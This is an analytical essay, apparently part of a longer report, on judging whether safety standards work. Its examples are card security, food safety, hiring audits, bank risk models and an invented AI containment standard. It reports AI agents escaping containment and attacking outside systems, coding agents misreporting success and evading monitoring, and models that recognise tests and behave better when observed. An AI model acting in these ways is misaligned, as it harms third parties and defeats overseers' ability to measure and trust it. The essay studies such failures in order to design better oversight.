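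In the hospital case, investigators find that the agent got out by leaving instructions on a shared disk, and that staff had last rehearsed stopping all runs 45 days earlier, although the standard requires a rehearsal every month. Even a perfect rehearsal the day before would not have prevented the break-in, because it took four minutes and the standard allows staff ten minutes to stop the runs. The investigators therefore continue past question 2, where a supporter of the standard would like to stop and call this non-conformity. At question 4, they find that the assumption that every connection leaves through the gateway had failed, so the drafters need to add a requirement about shared disks.

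The invented standard's own falsification condition would have excluded this case, because it counts a break-in only if an inspector has confirmed all four controls. Most organisations miss some requirement on most days, so a condition worded like this may never apply. The drafters should add that a missed requirement rules out a case only if meeting it would have prevented the harm. Investigators will often be unsure whether it would have, so the drafters also have to say how to count doubtful cases. I would count them against the standard, even though this will cause some false alarms, because the standard's supporters usually have more influence over the investigation than its critics do.

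Question 6 addresses a subtler excuse, that the standard would have worked if companies had followed it. Doctors distinguish between whether a drug works in patients who take it and whether prescribing it helps, given that some patients forget their pills. A regulator cares mainly about the second kind of result, so a requirement that companies cannot keep up for more than a week is of little use, even if it would work when followed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates adequacy from adherence, but low adherence can itself be a reason to doubt adequacy.

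### The payment-card standard

In 2006 five card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, founded a council to maintain one security standard for everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. The standard, PCI DSS, has 12 detailed requirements on matters such as stored card numbers, software patches and network monitoring. Outside assessors examine larger merchants, while smaller ones certify themselves.

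In March 2009, after thieves had stolen card data from several companies that had passed their assessments, the council's general manager, Russo, defended the standard before a committee of the US House of Representatives. He testified that the council's members had never found a breached organisation that was in full compliance at the time of the breach (Russo, 2009, *Do the Payment Card Industry Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*). Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, had said that month that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" (CU Times, 2009, *Visa security executive reaffirms support of data*).

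Russo explained that an assessment is only a snapshot. He compared compliance to a feature film in which the company has to comply in every frame. Staff might delay a software patch or stop following the logging rules the day after the assessor leaves. This is a fair point about L. Visa also answered question 3. Its head of fraud control, Joseph Majka, wrote in the hearing record that outside investigators had found gaps in every case, and that these were "major contributors to the breach" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

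If the claim reports what investigators found, it is falsifiable, because a single investigation that found a breached company fully compliant would refute it. It becomes an evasion when people infer non-compliance from the breach itself. According to Vijayan (2015), the council made this inference, arguing that fully compliant companies cannot be breached, so any breached company was not compliant. Russo had been more careful in 2009, conceding that there is no such thing as perfect security.

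Even an honest investigator can make the inference if a requirement is vague. The council supported its case with a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that 95 percent of breached organisations had lacked *effective* tracking and monitoring of network access. If thieves spend months on a network without anyone noticing, an investigator will naturally conclude that the monitoring was not effective. But the investigator is then judging conformity by the breach itself, as would also happen under a standard that asked for "adequate" containment.

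The timing of the breach at Hannaford, a supermarket chain, is hard to reconcile with the snapshot reply. According to the House committee, Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and it received its certificate of compliance the next day. A lapse after certification could hardly explain the theft. The assessor may have finished the examination weeks earlier, and Hannaford may have lapsed before the certificate was issued. Otherwise, either the assessor missed a gap or Hannaford was compliant during the theft. If it was compliant, the theft counts against the requirements themselves.

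Outsiders usually could not tell whether the standard was inadequate or had not been followed. When the committee asked how Heartland, a payment processor that had passed its assessment, had failed to comply, Visa cited a confidentiality agreement and suggested asking Heartland. Some companies disputed the finding that they had not complied. The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach* reports that the retailer Genesco sued Visa over its fines and claimed that it had been in compliance "at the time of intrusion and all other relevant times". A litigant's claim proves little, but the method of the theft is relevant to whether the standard was adequate. eWeek reports that the attackers installed a program that copied card data on its way from Genesco to its banks. PCI DSS, as Majka described it in 2009, required encryption on public networks but not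 on a private connection between a merchant and a processor.

So a company could apparently have met the encryption requirement and still sent readable card numbers over its private network. Asked about this, Majka said that the other requirements, "when implemented properly", should keep criminals out of the private network and detect any who got in. On that reasoning, a thief on the private network shows that the company implemented one of those requirements badly. A defender of the standard would need to say which one, and how an assessor could have noticed before the theft.

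### What the clean record is worth

Suppose that investigators examine 20 breached companies and find none in full compliance. How impressive this is depends on how many companies comply in general. If PCI DSS gave no protection at all, and only 5 percent of companies were in full compliance on a given day, the probability of finding no compliant company among the 20 would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Even if the standard were useless, a clean record like this would occur more than a third of the time. If half of all companies complied, the probability would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so the clean record would be strong evidence that compliance protects.

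We therefore need to know what share of companies without a breach complied fully. eWeek reports that Verizon made such a comparison in 2010 and found that breached companies were far less likely to have complied. This is better evidence than the clean record alone, but investigators who spend weeks on a network after a theft will probably find more gaps than an assessor on a yearly visit. It would be fairer to mix breached companies' records from before the breach with the records of similar companies that had none. Assessors would then mark which requirements each company met, without knowing which companies had been breached.

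After investigators found in 2007 that insecure wireless networks lay behind several thefts, the council changed the wireless requirements in version 1.2 of the standard. This follows the recommendation in question 6, because repeated failures led the council to change the requirements even though, on its account, none of the companies had fully complied. Visa's current rules also allow for the possibility that a breached company had complied. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa may waive penalties if a forensic investigation shows no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. Since money depends on that finding, it would be better if neither Visa nor the merchant chose the investigator.

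### Validation and verification

Food-safety specialists use different terms for checking whether a control works and checking whether anyone applied it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, defines validation as obtaining evidence that a control measure, "if properly implemented, is capable of controlling the hazard to a specified outcome". It defines verification as checking whether the measure is or has been operating as intended. Food Safety Magazine prints both definitions, along with a third Codex term, monitoring, which means taking planned measurements during operation.

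The words "if properly implemented" let people test R while holding conformity fixed. Suppose a rule says to cook meat patties at 70°C for two minutes. To validate the rule, laboratory staff can put a known number of bacteria into some patties, cook them exactly as it says and count the survivors. If too many survive, the rule is inadequate, because the staff followed it exactly. To verify that a restaurant follows the rule, an inspector checks its thermometer and records. If the laboratory results were good but the records show patties cooked at 58°C, the outbreak that follows comes from a failure to follow the rule.

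The US federal rule quoted in Beef Research's *Validation versus verification* requires a meat plant to validate that its plan is adequate to control the hazards it identified and to verify that staff are carrying the plan out. The same page notes that a US advisory committee treats validation as part of verification, so readers need to check how a document uses the words. In the payment-card industry, a company with "validated compliance" has only passed what Codex would call verification.

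PCI DSS's drafters could validate it, in the Codex sense, by building a network that meets all 12 requirements, having independent assessors watch it, and paying skilled attackers to steal planted card numbers. If the attackers succeeded while the assessors still found full compliance, that would be evidence against the claim that the standard is sufficient, obtained without any real customer losing money.

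Such a test still depends on the attackers' skill, and a laboratory network is tidier than a company's. Validation also goes out of date when the hazard changes, since a cooking time that kills one bacterium may not kill a more heat-resistant one. Validation matters more when rules prescribe an outcome and leave the method open, because producers who choose their own controls have to demonstrate that these work. The Codex Committee on Food Hygiene's *Proposed Draft Guidelines for the Validation of Food Hygiene Control Measures* (2001) gives this as a reason why guidance is needed. The same applies to AI developers who choose their own safeguards.

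Reading the requirements carefully cannot replace either activity. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union by what the official documents provide. They state that the scores do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds or what the policies achieve. A government could therefore get a high score for rules that companies ignore or that companies follow to no effect.

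### When nobody can see who conforms

To verify compliance with a standard, someone has to find out which parties it applies to and whether they meet it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, left both questions largely to employers. Employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote must have the tools independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

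The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

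*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to find out how many employers followed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, mostly a random sample of companies that had hired the university's graduates or were leading internship providers. They searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about any audits or notices the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

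The students found no published audit for about 95 percent of employers, but the study cannot show how many of these employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Others may have an audit but be hiding it, or have put it on a page that the students never found. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document means a broken rule. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

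The published audits are not much help in judging the software either. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, which could mean that the tools are mostly fair or that employers are withholding bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because publishing it can expose them to a lawsuit. The city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

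Government inspectors did not do much better than the students. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state auditors called that enforcement "ineffective". According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one compliance problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The 17 are only potential violations, but the difference between the two checks is so large that the city's earlier result is very weak evidence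 of compliance.

Suppose a rejected applicant proves that an employer's software discriminated against her. Investigators would still have trouble answering the first two questions in the table. The law sets no level of discrimination that her case could exceed, and if the employer published no audit, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was required to. To fix the first problem, the city would have to state how much discrimination the law is supposed to prevent. To fix the second, it could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software in one public register, and inspect a random sample of the statements.

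### Comparing parties that conform with parties that do not

With reliable records of conformity, researchers can ask whether parties that conform suffer less harm than those that don't. They should count harm in the same way for both groups and over the same amount of use. The main difficulty is that parties choose for themselves whether to conform, a problem that careful shipowners posed in the 1880s.

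This is why a useless standard can look very good. Suppose there are 1,000 careful companies and 1,000 careless ones, and each year 2 percent of the careful companies and 10 percent of the careless ones have a breach. The standard doesn't change any company's risk, but 800 of the careful companies adopt it and only 200 of the careless ones do.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Breaches in a year |
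|---|---|---|---|
| **Conform** | 800, with 16 breaches | 200, with 20 breaches | 36 per 1,000 |
| **Do not conform** | 200, with 4 breaches | 800, with 80 breaches | 84 per 1,000 |

Conforming companies have fewer than half as many breaches as other companies, but the standard causes none of the difference. The bias can also make the standard look worse than it is, if companies that attackers already target adopt it first.

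Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of similar size and past record, or by following the same companies before and after they adopt the standard. A better comparison is possible when something other than the company's own choice decides who has to conform. If a law applies only to companies with more than 500 employees, those with 510 and those with 490 should otherwise be much alike. Researchers can then compare all the companies just above the threshold with all those just below it, whether or not they conformed. This measures the effect of imposing the standard, including the effect of companies ignoring it.

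Harm can also move from one group to the other. At the hearing on PCI DSS, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, cited British figures on cards with a chip and a PIN. Losses on transactions had fallen from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46 percent between 2006 and 2007, because criminals used the cards in countries that had not adopted the technology. Comparing Britain with those countries would have overstated the chips' benefit, because some of the fraud had moved abroad.

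There are too few AI developers for most of these methods to work. Suppose that six companies train the most capable models and three of them conform to a standard. The most favourable result for the standard would be a year in which all three non-conforming companies have a serious escape and no conforming company does. If escapes struck three of the six companies at random, this would still happen one time in 20, because there are 20 equally likely sets of three. Even after the containment failures of 2026, researchers would have to study events more frequent than serious escapes, or compare training runs within one company. For example, a developer could add an extra control to a random half of its training runs and count blocked and unblocked attempts to connect outside. That would avoid self-selection, but it would test only one control at one company and leave open whether the whole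 standard is sufficient.

Changing technology limits what any of these comparisons can establish. A study that follows developers for three years will include agents of very different ability, and the oldest results may no longer apply by publication. If conforming companies also train the newest models, they may have more escapes because their agents are more capable, which would make the standard look harmful. Comparing agents of similar ability would help, provided that both conforming and non-conforming companies have such agents.

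ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, gives researchers many more cases because factories all over the world hold certificates. It sets no limit on emissions. Researchers can compare the change in emissions at factories before and after certification with the change at similar factories that never sought a certificate. A good study could show that certification goes with a faster fall in pollution, but it would still have to rule out that managers sought the certificate because they were already cleaning up. Researchers could perhaps do this by using the date on which a large customer began to demand the certificate.

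A study that found no difference would also be hard to interpret because a certificate shows that an auditor was satisfied, and some factories may keep the required documents without changing how they work. The procedure might be useless, or it might work well in the few factories that follow it. Researchers would need to observe what managers do between audits to find out which. Even a clear reduction in emissions would support only the claim that the standard helps, not that it is sufficient, since a certified factory could cut its emissions by 5 percent and still poison the river.

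## Deciding how much evidence shows the standard insufficient

The invented containment standard allows a developer at most 1 unauthorised external action per 10,000 agent runs in a year. Its promise is false if a conforming developer's rate is higher "by more than chance would explain", but the drafters have yet to say how many actions that is. A developer's true rate is the rate it would show over an enormous number of similar runs. If that rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer with 10,000 runs a year will still have two or more unauthorised actions in over a quarter of years. A developer with the same number of runs and a true rate of 5 in 10,000 will have three or fewer in over a quarter of years, so a count of two or three could easily come from either developer.

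### False alarms and missed failures

The drafters need a trigger, which here is the number of unauthorised actions at which someone must review the standard. The trigger can prompt a review when the standard is adequate, which is a false alarm (type 1 error), or fail to prompt one when the standard is inadequate, which is a missed failure (type 2 error).

Both can be calculated in advance. When many runs each have the same small chance of an unauthorised action, and no run affects another, the number of actions in a year follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k actions is

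P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the expected number, the number of runs times the true rate. At the promised rate, 10,000 runs give λ = 1. The probability that a trigger of four fires is then

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019,

which is a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. If the true rate is 5 in 10,000, λ is 5 and the probability is

1 − e⁻⁵(1 + 5 + 25/2 + 125/6) ≈ 0.735,

so the trigger catches this failure about 73 percent of the time. Other triggers give other mixtures of the two errors.

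| Trigger (actions in 10,000 runs) | False alarm, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Missed failure, if the true rate is 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 44.0% |

For a fixed number of runs, the drafters can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, but adding runs can reduce both. With 20,000 runs, λ is 2 at the promised rate and 10 at five times that rate. A trigger of six then gives a false alarm about 2 percent of the time and detects the fivefold rate about 93 percent of the time.

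Smaller excesses are much harder to detect. If the true rate is only double the promised one, the trigger of four detects it in 14 percent of years, and the trigger of six in 21 percent. To detect a doubled rate about 96 percent of the time while keeping false alarms near 2 percent, a developer would need about 200,000 runs and a trigger of 30. The drafters should state how large an excess the trigger is meant to detect. Otherwise, people will take a year below the trigger as evidence against excesses that the trigger would probably have missed.

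A trigger of four seldom fires by mistake, which may look cautious but mainly protects the standard. Raising the trigger from three to four removes 6 percentage points of false alarms and adds 14 points of missed failures. If the drafters think the fivefold rate is as likely as the promised one, the change is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than twice as much harm as a missed failure. That is hard to believe when a false alarm leads to a few weeks of review and a missed failure means another year of agents getting out. If the drafters are 90 percent sure that the standard is adequate, the change is worthwhile if a false alarm does more than about a quarter as much harm as a missed failure. People who wrote a standard tend to be sure of it, so someone else should probably estimate how likely it is to be adequate.

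False alarms also become more likely with more developers or more years. If ten developers each have 10,000 runs and a true rate exactly as promised, the probability that at least one reaches four actions in a given year is about 17 percent. The same probability applies to one developer watched for ten years. The drafters can set a higher trigger for any single developer and add a second trigger for the combined count, which would draw on ten times as much data. They should set both before seeing the counts, since the worst of ten developers will usually look bad to someone who picks it out afterwards.

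The standard separately promises that no agent will gain access to another organisation's systems. A single break-in would refute that promise, so none of this arithmetic applies to it.

### Agents that act together

The Poisson calculation assumes that runs are independent, but agents in training are often copies of the same model working behind the same gateway. If one copy finds a way out, others with similar tasks will probably find it too. Agents may also help each other, for example by leaving instructions on a shared disk.

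To see how much this matters, suppose unauthorised actions always come in groups of five. At the promised rate, a developer with 10,000 runs still averages one action a year, so it has one group every five years. A single group is enough to reach the trigger of four, and the probability of at least one group in a year is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18.

False alarms have risen from 2 percent to 18 percent. Missed failures have also risen, from about 27 percent to 37 percent, because at five times the promised rate the developer averages one group a year and sees none in e⁻¹, or 37 percent, of years. The developer's 10,000 runs provide much less information than 10,000 independent runs would.

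The drafters could count incidents instead of runs, treating runs as one incident if the agents exchanged messages or used the same flaw. They would then have to rewrite the promise to refer to the rate of incidents rather than the rate of runs. They would also need a limit on the size of an incident. Otherwise, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would count as one incident, however many agents joined it.

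### The Basel rule for banks' risk models

Bank supervisors have had a written trigger of this kind since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Capital is the bank's own money, which can absorb a loss. A bank that wanted to hold less could use a model that understates its risk, so the committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) compares each model's forecasts with what happened.

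Every day the model produces a figure called value at risk, which the next day's loss should exceed only 1 percent of the time. A day on which the loss is larger is an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should have 2.5 on average, and the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the terms for zero to four exceptions gives

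0.081 + 0.205 + 0.257 + 0.215 + 0.134 ≈ 0.892.

An accurate model therefore has five or more exceptions 10.8 percent of the time, which agrees with the table in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version of the rule. The table also gives the probabilities for models that cover fewer days than they should, so one can calculate how often each kind of model falls in each of the Committee's three zones.

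| Days the model really covers | Green zone (0–4 exceptions) | Amber zone (5–9) | Red zone (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single threshold works well here. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject more than a tenth of accurate models and still accept 44 percent of those that cover only 98 percent of days. If they waited for ten exceptions, they would reject an accurate model only about once in 4,000 tries, but they would accept a model that covers 97 percent of days 78 percent of the time. The difference between 97 and 99 percent is larger than it looks, because if daily results follow a normal distribution, a figure that covers 99 percent of days is nearly 25 percent larger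 than one that covers 97 percent.

The Committee therefore made the response depend on the strength of the evidence. The Basel Committee's current rule, *Internal models approach*, sets a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises in the middle zone from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. Under the 1996 document, a bank in the middle zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid the increase. The Committee wrote there that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", and listed explanations a bank might offer, such as a computer dividing by the wrong number or a sudden change in the markets.

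Under the current rule, a day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot calculate its result or its value at risk, so a bank gains nothing by losing its records. The containment standard could likewise count any run without a complete gateway record as an unauthorised action. One broken recorder could then cause hundreds of false alarms, so the drafters would need to treat these as a single incident.

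The Committee also named independence between observations as the test's main assumption, and conceded that a sudden shift in financial markets could cause many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. In that case, a supervisor might only require the bank to update its model quickly. The Committee allowed this excuse only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". That limit seems wise, because a bank with ten exceptions can usually argue that its circumstances were extraordinary.

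Three zones would suit the containment standard better than its single trigger of four actions. With 10,000 runs a year, the drafters could do nothing at zero to two actions, demand an explanation at three to five, and presume the promise false at six or more. A developer at the promised rate would reach the top zone about once in 1,700 years, while one at five times that rate would avoid having to explain in only 12 percent of years.

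However, the Basel test measures the accuracy of each bank's model, not whether the capital requirement is high enough. Suppose a bank's model is perfectly accurate and has two or three exceptions every year, but the multiplier is too low for the bank to survive a long crisis. The bank would stay in the green zone until it ran out of money. To test the requirement, supervisors would have to count the banks that failed despite holding all the required capital, or estimate how large a loss the requirement would have covered in past crises. The backtest checks only one part of conformity to the standard, so finding that nearly all models are green is very little evidence that the standard is adequate.

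### Harms too rare to count

A bank's model produces 250 results a year. The harms that worry people most about AI may not have occurred even once, and then waiting provides hardly any evidence. Compare a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 100. The probability of twenty quiet years is 0.999²⁰, or 0.980, under the first and 0.99²⁰, or 0.818, under the second. Their ratio is

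0.980 / 0.818 ≈ 1.2.

Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now put the lower one at about 55 percent. Roughly 250 years without a catastrophe would favour the lower risk by a factor of ten. A single catastrophe, which the standard is meant to prevent, would favour the higher risk by the same factor in one year.

The "rule of three" gives the general limit. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without a failure, and ask how high its failure probability p could be before such a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time, the highest unsurprising value satisfies

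(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 10,000 clean runs, a developer can say only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. To support the promised rate of 1 in 10,000 from a clean record alone, it would need 30,000 clean runs. After twenty years without an incident, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 14 percent a year, which is too high to be reassuring. The fictional RobotCorp would need 30,000 clean quarters, or 7,500 years, to support its claim that the chance of unacceptable harm in three months is below 1 in 10,000.

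The probability that the risk is below 3/n also depends on what was known before the trials, so the rule does not put it at 95 percent. The rule also helps little if the trials are too similar. Ten thousand runs of the same easy task might provide only as much evidence as a few dozen varied ones, and years without incidents among weak agents are poor evidence about strong ones. A standard that promises to prevent catastrophe therefore has to rest mostly on its stated assumptions and on events that are more common than catastrophe.

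### Precursors

A precursor is a near miss or lesser failure that tends to come before serious harm and happens more often. Precursors are useful mostly because changes in the rate of frequent events are easier to detect. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Two percent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions, enough to measure each rate to within about 15 percent of its value if the sessions are independent. Anyone tracking these rates would quickly notice if they doubled, but a doubling in the rate of serious break-ins might go unnoticed for decades.

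But an agent that deletes a failing test and reports success is a long way from one that breaks into a hospital. Before drafters count the first as evidence about the second, they need to know how the two are connected. The expected number of harms is

(precursors × share of precursors that lead to harm) + harms that had no precursor.

Counting precursors doesn't give the number of harms unless we know what share of precursors lead to harm. If most harms come without a precursor, even a perfect count will miss them.

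The share also has to stay roughly constant when people act on the count. Suppose the gateway blocks 200 attempted connections a year, 190 to weather sites and other harmless places and 10 to the login pages of other organisations. The developer then instructs its agents not to check the weather, and the count falls by 90 percent to 20, but the 10 attempts on other organisations remain. This is especially likely when the developer's permission to continue depends on the count, because harmless attempts are usually the easiest to eliminate.

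The count of near misses also has to account for changes in detection. A developer that installs a better monitor will find more near misses, so its environment may look more dangerous even if it has become safer. To correct for this, the drafters could plant a known number of unauthorised connections each year and divide the near-miss count by the share of them that the monitor found.

The share of precursors that lead to serious harm is difficult to measure because serious harms are rare. Researchers can stage the later steps in a sealed copy of the environment, with an imitation hospital outside the gateway, and count how many attempts would have ended in a break-in. They can also predict how the number of serious incidents will change with the number of precursors, then compare developers or periods. If they predict that twice as many precursors will mean about twice as many serious incidents,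 and this doesn't hold over several years and several developers, the drafters should drop the precursor or find a better one.

OpenAI has made a similar check on an easier indicator, testing whether the rate at which its models misbehave in public conversations matches the rate in private use. It took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write a new final reply to each. Another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compared the rates with its best estimates from real use. Few developers could make the same comparison for catastrophic harm, because it requires some real cases of that harm. They could make it for lesser harms, which would at least expose indicators that fail on easy questions.

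If the drafters use precursors to estimate how often harm will occur, they need to know what share of precursors lead to harm. They do not need to know this to count a precursor as evidence against the standard when it contradicts one of the standard's assumptions, as a connection missing from the gateway's records would.

### Models that recognise tests

So far the calculations have assumed that an agent misbehaves as often when someone is measuring it as at other times. For serious harm, developers often have to rely on tests, since they can't wait for the harm to occur in use. If a model recognises a test and behaves better in it, the measured rate is

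r × a + (1 − r) × b,

where r is the share of tests it recognises, a is its rate of misbehaviour in those, and b is its rate when it notices nothing. Suppose an agent would take unauthorised actions in 5 of 10,000 runs, but recognises 80 percent of tests and then does so in only 1 of 10,000. The measured rate will be 1.8 in 10,000. In 10,000 test runs, the trigger of four now catches the failure 11 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. A larger number of tests would only measure the 1.8 more precisely.

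There is some evidence that models behave this way. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in a talk that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it (Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). In a more recent experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line in the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of attempts without the line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent.

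The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is still a useful warning about trends. On a benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who watched only that benchmark would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by two thirds. But Fable 5.2 also exploited the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

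OpenAI's newest measurements, by contrast, found that models did worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in comparable real situations, and all six showed this gap. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae reports that the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, even though they said more often in their reasoning that they were being tested (57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases).

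The explanation seems to lie in what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warnings for planted instructions and ignored them. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved their results substantially in opposite directions.

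Six models are a small sample, and the match between tests and real cases was approximate. Still, the result rules out a simple correction, such as doubling every rate of misbehaviour measured in a test, because recognising a test can make the same model look too dangerous in one test and too safe in the next. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) similarly warned that test recognition could lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use, and that each generation of models is better at noticing tests.

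Missed failures are a greater worry for a safety standard than false alarms. A developer that sees a bad result has a reason to investigate and may discover that the model misunderstood the test, but one that sees a good result usually looks no further. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds informed by model evaluations, so a misleadingly good result can lead directly to weaker safeguards.

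Nobody knows how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without saying so. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although that stage included no alignment training (OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026). In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, talk about graders and oversight later fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of attempts, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In the second case, a trigger based on that test would miss a failure, because the model would look repaired.

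Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results in either direction.

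The problem affects more than one company. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. A standard whose error rates were right for last year's models may therefore miss far more failures in this year's.

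One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and seeing how a new model would continue them. This helps most with ordinary misbehaviour. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that models can recognise even these simulations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

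OpenAI also uses auditing agents that spend a lot of computing power searching for failures. Infobae reports that they caught models using other people's credentials and trying to leave a sealed environment to recover lost data. One such discovery could refute a promise that doesn't specify a failure rate. But the auditors choose the situations most likely to cause trouble, so the number of failures they find is a poor measure of how often failures occur in normal use and can't be compared with a promised rate of 1 in 10,000.

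For the containment standard, the best count comes from the outside monitor during actual training, because it records what agents do in the environment the promise covers. Even there, an agent may behave well only when it believes someone is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that concludes from the sensitivity of the data that nobody is likely to log its actions. The drafters can check for this by using the outside monitor to secretly record runs in which the logs look complete to the agent and runs in which they seem to have gaps, then comparing the two.

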